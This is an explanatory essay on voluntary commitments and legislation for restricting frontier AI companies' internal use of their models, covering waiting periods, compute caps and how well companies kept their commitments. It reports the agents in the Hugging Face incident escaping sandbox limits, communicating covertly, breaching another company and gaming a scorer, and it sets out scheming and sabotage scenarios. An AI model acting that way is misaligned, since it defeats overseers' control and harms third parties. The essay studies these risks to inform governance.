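# Voluntary Commitments and Legislation as Ways to Restrict Risky Internal Deployment of AI Models

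## What internal deployment is and why it is hard to govern

Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI model it built for its own work, whether or not it ever sells the model. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. These companies use new models internally before customers can, sometimes for months, and one of the most valuable uses is research on the next model. Companies could restrict internal deployment through promises they make alone or together, and governments could restrict it through rules they enact and enforce. Both approaches are difficult because almost nobody outside a company can see which models it is using internally or how.

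### From training to release

A company first trains a model, using enormous amounts of computation and data to set its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The company then tests the model on artificial tasks to learn what it can do, and may eventually release it to customers or the public. Internal deployment can begin before release and continue long after it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes an internally deployed system, which already performs tasks and produces value but only inside the organisation that made it, from a system in development, which is not yet operational.

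Suppose a company has just trained a model and runs many copies of it as agents, which take actions on a computer in pursuit of a goal. The agents propose changes to the training method, write the code to try them, run the experiments and add the successful changes to the software that will train the next model. Nobody outside the company has bought the model or seen this work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, described such an arrangement as a plausible future. Parts of it are now ordinary practice. OpenAI's researchers have used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing the large majority of the code that went into the company's own software, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,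 OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues count only systems available exclusively to the developer. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this leaves out models the company also sells. They define internal deployment by the task, and include work that shapes the developer's own systems, such as AI research, producing training data and maintaining core infrastructure. Under the narrower definition, a company could escape a rule by putting the model on sale while its agents continued the same research.

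Research is also the use that can lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a model helps build a better model, which then helps build a better one again. Stix and colleagues illustrate the scale with a rough calculation. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, so that the same performance needs a third of the training computation a year later. If an internal model raised that yearly factor from three to nine, a year's progress at the old rate would take six months, since half a year would multiply efficiency by 9^0.5 = 3. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate, but although the yearly factor triples, the speed of progress only doubles. The calculation assumes the boost and holds it constant; recursive self-improvement would begin if each new model raised the factor again.

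Evidence that something like this has started comes largely from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that its staff became four times as productive on average with its Mythos Preview model, although more productive staff do not necessarily make models improve faster. Anthropic's chief executive went further in September 2026, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

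### Why rules about products miss it

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025. The essay explains why testing before sale works for cars, toys and medical devices. These products mainly endanger the people who use them, so they do little harm before they are sold. A powerful model, however, can harm people who never use it, even before its developer releases it.

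Selling a model also brings complaints from customers and scrutiny from researchers, journalists and rivals. Internal use brings neither, as Kwon and Casper point out, so a regulator learns which systems exist inside a company, and what they do there, only from what the company chooses to disclose. Legal power to demand documents is of limited help, because the regulator has to know what to ask for and from whom.

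It is also unclear what an inspector would approve. A product comes in versions, but staff may retrain an internal system, rewrite its instructions or connect it to other systems at any time, with no launch date to prompt a new review. The internal system may also differ a good deal from the model that customers eventually get. Companies often work with "helpful-only" versions, which carry out any request, and an internal research system may have permission to read and change the company's code and start training runs. A certificate for the released version would not cover many of these differences.

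Companies also face less commercial pressure to prevent misbehavior in models they deploy internally. A chatbot that misbehaves in public drives away customers and damages its maker's reputation, but an internal one does so only if somebody finds out. The reach of existing law is also unsettled. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats even the application of the European Union's main AI statute to internal deployment as an open question.

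### What could go wrong, and what would be lost

Stix and colleagues' first concern is that companies could lose control of AI systems by using them to do AI research. They argue that such a system could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and that no one has a robust method of ruling this out. Suppose a company gives a misaligned system the broad task of improving AI research. The system does well, so staff give it more computing power and less supervision. Safety reviews slow it down, so its results look better each time it works around one, and training reinforces the workaround. Eventually it conceals what it is doing, which researchers call scheming, and by then it is helping to build its own successors. Charnock and colleagues write that a compromised model could, for example, skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or tamper with the data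 that trains the next model.

It is unclear how likely this scenario is. When Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the only evidence of scheming was rather incompetent attempts in controlled settings, and they acknowledged that there was no public evidence about the permissions companies gave their internal systems. The scenario also requires staff to keep extending trust without noticing. It is still hard to dismiss, because a company that replaces its research system whenever a better one appears has little time to examine any of them.

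A model can be stolen without misbehaving. Its weights are data, and anyone who copies them has the model without the access limits its developer set. METR notes that stopping internal use removes the danger from that use, but a thief can still take the model once it exists. A developer that halts internal use therefore still needs strong security to prevent theft.

A company could also pose a risk while keeping perfect control of its model. METR doubts that society wants a few people deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems. Stix and colleagues describe an extreme case. If rapid progress came from better software, it would need no new data centre, and outsiders would lose one of the few signs they can now watch for. An executive and a handful of trusted researchers might then control a system better than any expert at persuasion or cyber operations, and could use it against an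 elected government. This is the most speculative of the scenarios, since it requires both a huge gain in ability and keeping that gain secret. So far companies have not been that secretive. Anthropic voluntarily published test results for Mythos before releasing it, including a leap in its ability to attack computer systems.

Internal deployment also has benefits, which a blanket ban would eliminate. It gives developers time to find faults before they release a model to the public. OpenAI finished its speech model Voice Engine in late 2022, made it available only in early 2024, and used the early version for safety research in between. Google DeepMind expects that AI will have to do most of the intellectual work of AI safety for that work to keep pace with what the models can do. Amodei thinks the systems of 2023 were too weak to show the failures that matter, whereas researchers can learn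 a lot from current ones about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Capable models can also help defenders by finding holes in a company's software before an attacker does.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an unreleased model harmed another company. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find the upper limit of their abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a small part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on public sale. The agents were supposed to work without internet access and, for the most part, without contact with one another. They got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

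Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It stopped the attack, reported it to the police and disclosed it publicly on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19. Its staff linked the company's agents to the intrusion the next day, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on July 21. Forlini (2026) stresses in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had been unaware of the breach for about a week. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand what that meant.

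The damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models on its site, but was still checking whether the intruders had reached customer data. The agents also used a handful of accounts on other services and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Amodei calls the economic damage minimal, but fears that a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could, within six to twelve months, cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

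OpenAI brought in two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the test's tasks were impossible, and the agents had already found a way to produce the answers without solving them. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's first disclosure had instead described an attempt to steal the solutions. OpenAI's scorer never checked how the answers were obtained, so the agents gained nothing. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task but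 joined anyway, while a few declined.

This incident required persistence, a badly chosen task and thin supervision, but not a long-held secret plan of the kind Stix and colleagues describe. The difference between internal and external deployment shows most clearly in the supervision. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, and ran it on many of its training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT's customers get.

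The investigators had a lot of access by industry standards, but limits on their work restrict what outsiders can conclude from it. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and saw about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the dates, and the agreed scope left out how well its safeguards had worked. The investigators could not question the research model itself, and they had to use AI agents they considered unreliable to read most of the material. OpenAI could also redact anything non-public. On the question of whether the models had been internally deployed or used only for testing, it removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model, citing intellectual property.

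Based on the known facts, the episode was a test, so a rule that covered only the use of models for a company's own work might have missed it. Several outside experts thought the episode may have crossed the danger threshold at which OpenAI had promised to pause development, but the company had not confirmed this by late July. It did lock the research model away and pause some training, and its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold in late August.

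### Between a promise and a criminal law

OpenAI imposed that pause on itself and can lift it without anyone else's approval. A company can indefinitely keep its rules private and have its own staff check that it follows them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes how that checking could be done. Frontier companies go further when they publish their rules in safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Outsiders can then hold a company to its published rules, provided they can see what it does. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that someone other than management could notice a breach.

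Competitors can also make commitments jointly. By the spring of 2025, twenty companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were agreed around the 2024 summit in Seoul and include a promise to protect unreleased model weights against theft. A self-regulatory organisation would go further than a joint statement, because an industry body would write the rules and could punish members who broke them.

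Government involvement can range from supporting voluntary codes to imposing criminal penalties. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it sets out how signatories meet their duties under a binding law. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send the state regular summaries, but leaves the decision to use the model with the company. A stricter law could require a licence before internal use, or a fixed waiting period after training during which the company may not use a model to improve later ones, with fines for violations. The executive can also act against particular models. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. The strictest option is a criminal law, under which prosecutors could charge a company or its managers, and individuals could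 go to prison. Such a law would have to define the forbidden act far more exactly than a voluntary commitment does.

The order is only a rough guide to strength. A voluntary promise to host embedded evaluators may restrain a company more than a statute that requires a quarterly summary. The same measure can also appear at several points in the order. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators voluntarily and, in the same essay, called on governments to require them of its rivals. Competition is a large part of the reason, because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less careful ones. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Nolan notes that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

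## What a restriction on internal use has to specify

The employees who asked in July 2026 for tools to slow AI down together did not say what a slowdown would involve. Nearly four months later, Leicht (2026) still complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what "pacing" AI would mean or how to do it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of ability comes into existence, in one country or worldwide. Restricting internal deployment is one way to do that. A company's pledge and a law both have to specify which models they cover, what triggers them, which uses they bar and for how long, what they exempt, and who can lift the restriction.

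### The waiting period

One of the more specific proposals is a waiting period before a new model can work on its successors. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic adopted a short one, and its chief executive proposed a longer one for the whole industry.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. Anthropic has used models for years to speed up the arithmetic on its chips and to write code for filtering data, which Amodei considers unremarkable. At the other extreme, models would build their successors with no human intervening or understanding the work. Amodei thinks models cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let them. He proposes the waiting period as a way to draw a line between these two extremes.

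*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the wording of the proposed law, which would apply to "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities". For perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies could not use such a model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could later lengthen the period substantially.

Anthropic's own promise is narrower. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff may still use the model for safety and security work, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Amodei calls the arrangement an experiment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the 14-day period may be extended.

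### Which models, and what sets the rule off

A restriction on models that advance the frontier has to specify whether that means beating the developer's own previous best or every model in the world. The choice matters most for a company slightly behind the leader, which could use its newest model for research as soon as training ends if only the world's best model counts, while the leader would have to wait. Comparing each model with its developer's previous best would make every developer wait, including small ones whose models pose little danger. Amodei would exempt the small ones by applying his framework only to companies at or near the frontier, but "significantly greater capabilities" still needs a baseline for comparison.

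Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. His proposal, which Fortune (2026) reported in June, was a response to Anthropic setting its Fable 5 model to hand some customers' requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model without telling them. Under Howard's rule, the second-ranked lab could still advance the frontier by using the leader's model to build a better one, although Howard thought the rule would by definition prevent any advance. The ban would then apply to the new leader and no longer to the old one. Even while the ban applied to it, a leader could continue frontier work with its second-best model.

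The rule also needs a trigger. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, is the easiest to check because a developer knows roughly how much a run will need before it begins. But compute is only a proxy for ability, and it becomes a worse one over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the estimate that Stix and colleagues used, a developer that needs 10^26 operations to train a model today could train an equally able one in two years with a ninth as many. That is about 1.1 × 10^25, well below a threshold of 10^26.

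A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, safety frameworks usually include promises to stop deploying or developing a model if a worrying ability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. Amodei wants a law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Such a rule depends on tests that find the ability in time, and tests just before release come too late for internal use. Staff who want to keep using a model also have little reason to look hard for an ability that would force them to stop.

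Since the worry is that AI will speed up AI research, a rule could also set a threshold for the speed-up itself. Anthropic's safety framework has such a threshold, which the company counts as met if it either observes a dramatic acceleration or expects one. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

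Anthropic's statement shows why a drafter might want both tests. An outsider with the data can check an observed speed-up, but by the time it is clear in the data, the model has been doing the research for a while. A forecast can trigger a rule earlier, but it comes from the company that the rule would bind. To its credit, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its forecast, before its observations alone would have led it to. A company that faced a legal ban at the same threshold would have a strong reason to forecast slow progress, and a regulator would struggle to prove the forecast dishonest. Either test also needs a baseline estimate of how fast the company would have moved without AI, because more chips and staff speed up research too.

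Anthropic's waiting period avoids most of these problems because it begins with each new frontier model, whether or not anyone has found a dangerous ability or a faster pace of research. Its weak point is the definition of a new model. A company that improves its model in many small steps may never produce a version significantly better than the one before, even if the steps add up to a large advance within a year. A drafter could close this gap by comparing each version with the last one that completed the full waiting period.

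### Barred uses and the safety exemption

The 14-day promise judges research by its purpose, since it bars research "aimed at" improving future models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use a broader test for a different proposal. They count computing work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. Their main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support any of these. They count data filtering as restricted, while Amodei placed code for filtering data at the harmless end of his spectrum. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard and that there are many edge cases.

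A test based on purpose makes it easy to relabel work. For example, a team might use the new model to find out why its predecessor lost track of instructions during long tasks. The team can honestly log this as alignment research, but the fix also makes models better at long tasks and carries over to the next model. Dean and Larsen warn that companies can misclassify work in this way without explicit deception. Their own test would catch the project, but a waiting period that used their test would also stop much of the safety research that Anthropic's exemption is meant to protect.

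The exemption is worth having because keeping the newest model away from security work would leave defenders with weaker tools. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and according to Parekh its own models did much of the finding. The exemption's downside depends on how much safety research overlaps with capability research. Gan (2026) finds a similar dependence in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how a lab might divide its computing power. In that model, committing to a fixed share for safety before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability.

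A rule also has to say whether it covers customers' use of a model. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes restrictions on internal use alone from uniform ones, which also apply to external use. If the restriction is only internal, a company that releases a model immediately lets its rivals use it for AI research while its own staff wait. The company could also collect customers' conversations with the new model and train the next one on them, without assigning the new model to a research project. Dean and Larsen track this flow of data separately in their accounts for that reason.

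A uniform rule would close both gaps, but it would also hold back releases. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against this because when internal models are far ahead of public ones, AI is more likely to advance faster than society can understand it and react. A rule that held back only public release would also fail to address a loss of control that begins inside the company. The essay's example is AI 2027, a fictional scenario in which the decisive events come years before the catastrophe.

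### When the clock starts, and who can stop it

Anthropic's 14-day wait begins "after training", but a model is usable before training ends. Developers save copies during a run, and a late copy may be nearly as capable as the finished model. A company could use such a copy for research for weeks before declaring the run complete. It could also declare training over early and keep improving the model during the wait.

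Another definition avoids having to specify when training ends. Under what elifland and romeo call a deployment lag, a company may do AI research only with models no more capable than those it had trained a set number of months earlier. This also rules out unfinished models that are more capable than the older ones. But someone has to measure capability, which raises the same problems as capability thresholds. The two also describe a freeze, which bars any model above a chosen capability level from AI research, however old the model is.

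A company can evade even a well-worded restriction by running the forbidden work on computers nobody is monitoring. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this works against essentially any limit on what goes into AI research, including delays to internal deployment. Dean and Larsen consider computing power from outside the company one of the most worrying loopholes in their own scheme.

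The two versions of the waiting period differ more in who can lift them than in how long they last. Anthropic can shorten or drop its wait at any time, because it has promised an experiment, not a permanent commitment. Amodei's law would let an agency lengthen the wait, but the statute would also have to specify whether anyone could shorten it. An urgent security threat or a sudden advance by a foreign rival could plausibly justify doing so. But if a company could get a waiver by pointing to its competitors, it could avoid the wait when competition was closest.

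Competition already affects the length of the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of the pressure on AI labs from investors and rivals. Amodei replies, in effect, that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

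### A worked example

The figures are illustrative. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days, the rule covers all of them, and the company follows it exactly. The table shows the wait as a share of the time between models, for this company and for one that finishes a model every 60 days.

| Wait | New model every 120 days | New model every 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 23% |
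| 60 days | 50% | 100% |
| 90 days | 75% | 150% |

Research continues during the wait because the company still has its previous model. With a 90-day wait and a new model every 120 days, staff use each model for 30 days while it is the newest, then for another 90 days while its successor waits. They therefore spend three quarters of the time working with a model that is one generation old.

AI might speed up the research and shrink the cycle to 60 days. The company would then finish model A on day 0, B on day 60 and C on day 120. It would be allowed to use A from day 90, when B is already 30 days old, and B from day 150, when C is 30 days old. It would therefore never do capability research with its newest model. On average, it would work 1.5 generations behind (90/60), compared with 0.75 (90/120) in the slower cycle.

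So a fixed wait restricts a company more as its cycle gets faster, which is what Amodei wants from it. He calls it a control rod, after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. However quickly the company can train, a finished model can't help build another for 90 days. The 14-day version restricts the company much less, since even with a new model every 60 days, staff would have the latest one for 46 of those days.

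### How much time a wait buys

A wait that covers 75% of the cycle slows progress by less than 75%. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of accelerating AI research built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They say the delays are modest because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Still, each day of waiting causes more than two days of delay, presumably because the wait recurs with every generation.

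Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, reports results for two earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide distributions. They also assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A company that could use small updates without waiting would lose less time.

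Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates the total delay by hand. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, and that no progress happens during the waits. The delay is then 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström intends this as a scathing criticism of the 14-day promise, but the assumption of no progress makes his estimate more than twice as favourable as Gould and Bostock's 37 days.

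Amodei's standard is harder to meet. In his September essay he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. None of these estimates is close to a year. But two of them come from versions of the same group's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right. An agency could also lengthen the wait, and Lifland recommends a longer one.

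### Other ways to restrict internal use

A waiting period applies to every covered model, dangerous or not. A risk assessment before internal use, which Amodei also wants the law to require, can be more selective. It can let a safe model through at once and hold a dangerous one for longer than 90 days. But the outcome depends on the assessor's judgement, and a company that assesses its own model has a strong interest in finding it safe. Lifland doubts that contested judgement calls can be avoided given the current state of the science. A waiting period does not require anyone to agree on how dangerous a model is. The two can be combined, since a 60-day wait would give assessors that long to examine the model before it could be used to improve its successors.

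Requiring outside approval moves the decision from the company to a regulator or a licensed assessor. Lifland supports giving the government power to block internal deployment, despite expecting huge problems with it, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. An approval rule also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. If the model is then approved automatically, an understaffed agency will let most models through without completing a review, whereas if approval is refused, a backlog will block deployment for an unknown length of time.

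Legislators could instead cap the share of research that AI does, though that share is very hard to measure. A company could count the code that AI writes, but code is only part of research, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit for an experiment between the person who thought of it and the agents that ran it. Computing power is easier to measure, so Dean and Larsen would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research, whether people or AI agents direct the work. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed computing power goes to serving customers.

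Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI research, by a year. This is much longer than the delay Lifland estimates for a wait of 60 to 90 days, because a waiting period takes away only the newest model and the company can still spend all its computing power on research with the previous one. But a cap depends even more on the line between capability and safety research, so relabelling capability research as safety research would undermine it too. elifland and romeo rate caps as similar to lags and freezes or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag or freeze has more of its effect in the long run.

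Gan's results give less support to cutting capability research. In the baseline case, a lab that takes computing power from customers early and uses it for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. But the regulator in Gan's model has to respect a deadline for every capability milestone, which rules out long delays from the start. Gan's proposal also takes some computing power away from customers, whereas Dean and Larsen's example gives them much more.

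## What companies have promised and how well they have kept it

AI companies have made many public safety promises since 2023, but few restrict what staff may do with a model inside the company. The early promises mostly concern testing and reporting before release. Later ones also cover training and internal use, but they usually commit a company to monitoring its model without specifying when it must stop using it. Companies have kept their promises unevenly, and outsiders know least about whether they have kept the internal ones, because few people can see what runs on a company's servers.

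### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack them to find faults, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, encourage outsiders to report flaws, mark AI-generated content, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study AI's risks to society, and build AI to help with problems such as disease and climate change.

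Most of the companies' promises had little to do with internal deployment. They promised to red-team models before releasing them and to publish reports on significant public releases, so a company that kept a powerful model for its own research did not have to publish a report on it. The main exception was the promise to protect model weights, under which companies agreed to limit access to employees whose jobs required it and to set up a programme for detecting insiders who might steal or leak the weights. That restricts what happens inside a company, but it is aimed at theft, and an authorised employee could still use the model to help develop its successor.

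Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into specific actions and gave each company credit for those its public disclosures supported. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On model weight security, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

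A zero means that a company had published nothing that earned credit. The company may still have protected its weights, since security teams have good reasons to keep details quiet. The overall average also includes companies like Adobe and Palantir, which don't build frontier models. Still, two years after the promise, the public could not tell whether most signatories were keeping the part that applied to unreleased models.

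Melissa Heikkilä had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago* (MIT Technology Review, 2024). She found better red-teaming and more watermarking, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Her article relied largely on the companies' own answers, so it is weaker evidence than a scored comparison, but both found the same gaps.

In the same month as the White House commitments, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the research team never received anything close to that share and that the company repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI had dissolved the team before the report appeared. The pledge was more measurable than the White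 House commitments, but the public learned how OpenAI had allocated its computing power only because people talked to a reporter. A voluntary cap on capability research would be similarly hard for outsiders to check.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 contained stronger written promises. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later. They promised to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each company also promised to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them.

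A promise to stop developing a dangerous model restricts internal work even if no one plans to sell the model. The word "deploy" is less clear, because the text does not specify whether it includes internal use. Each company also chose its own thresholds, so a company that set them very high could keep the promise without ever having to stop developing or deploying a model.

The signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish safety frameworks. METR counted twelve companies with published policies in March, all of them signatories, so at least eight of the twenty missed the deadline. Mistral AI, a leading French developer, was among them. One of the twelve, xAI, had published only a draft, which applied to models it was not yet developing. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that deadline as well, and published the final version in August 2025.

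Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to check. 40% of the signatories missed the deadline for doing so, which is a bad sign for the harder parts, although most of the leading American companies met it.

It is harder to verify that a company follows its framework than that it has published one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said it was meeting its public commitments. The dispute was about what counts as a release, and outsiders can at least observe when a model becomes available to the public. A similar dispute about internal deployment might never start, because nobody outside the company would know that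 the model was in use.

### What the companies' own frameworks require

A company's safety framework is usually more specific than a joint statement. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers agents deployed only internally if they substantially advance the frontier. The framework has two main levels of dangerous ability. A model at the "high" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the "critical" level also needs them during development.

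One of OpenAI's critical thresholds concerns recursive self-improvement. A model would cross it by working as a superhuman research scientist, or by cutting the time for a generational improvement to about four weeks, a fifth of what it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. The threshold is very high. If OpenAI detects the crossing only through the second test, and "several months" means three, the model will already have helped produce about three new generations before the halt begins. The first test could trigger a halt earlier, but it depends on OpenAI's judgement of when a model's research ability has become superhuman.

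Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable, before it releases a model that reaches certain levels of dangerous ability. In September 2025 it extended this requirement to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. This is one of the clearest promises by a frontier company to review internal use itself. Google DeepMind decides which deployments count as large-scale and whether the safety case is adequate.

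Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has relied heavily on risk reports since its third version, published in February 2026. Anthropic promised to publish these reports every three to six months. They cover risks both outside the company and inside it, including the possibility that a model sabotages its work there. Publishing a report gives outsiders something to dispute but does not restrict a model's use, whereas the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November 2026 does.

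### How companies rewrite their promises

The February 2026 version also removed Anthropic's best-known commitment. In 2023 the company had promised not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that, under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

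Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to bind the company unilaterally while competitors raced ahead. He has a point, because a careful company that stops might hand the lead to a careless one. But competitors were racing in 2023 too, and a promise that lapses when rivals do not follow gives little protection when people most want it. Chris Painter of METR worried that without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

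Anthropic had also narrowed a security promise in May 2025, when it revised the security standard for its third level of safeguards. The revised standard no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that process model weights. Few companies could stop such insiders, and a standard that nobody can meet is not much use. The timing is still awkward, because Anthropic made the change about a week before it first applied these safeguards to a model and had to meet the standard.

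Other companies' frameworks make some commitments depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 version allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them. Anthropic's previous policy had a similar clause, so its 2026 revision was a smaller change than it first appears.

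OpenAI's conditions are sensible, but the company decides whether it has met them. The clause also applies only when a rival releases a model. It would not cover a rival that kept a dangerous model for internal use, although OpenAI might want to respond to that too if it found out.

Companies have to revise their frameworks sometimes, because a test that was informative in 2023 may be trivial for a current model, and a fixed framework would soon measure the wrong things. One way to distinguish an honest update from a retreat is to check whether the company made the change before it knew that the old rule would put it at a disadvantage. Outsiders usually can't check this because they don't know which models the company already has.

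OpenAI began revising its Preparedness Framework again after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the revision also came after the company's Astra model had approached the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, a substantial amount for a company short of chips and evidence that it was changing its practices as well as the document. But it was also revising its thresholds while a model was approaching one of them.

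Accounts differ on who was applying the old framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported the disbanding of the responsible team in July, the month of the breach. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Outsiders could not easily check which account was correct.

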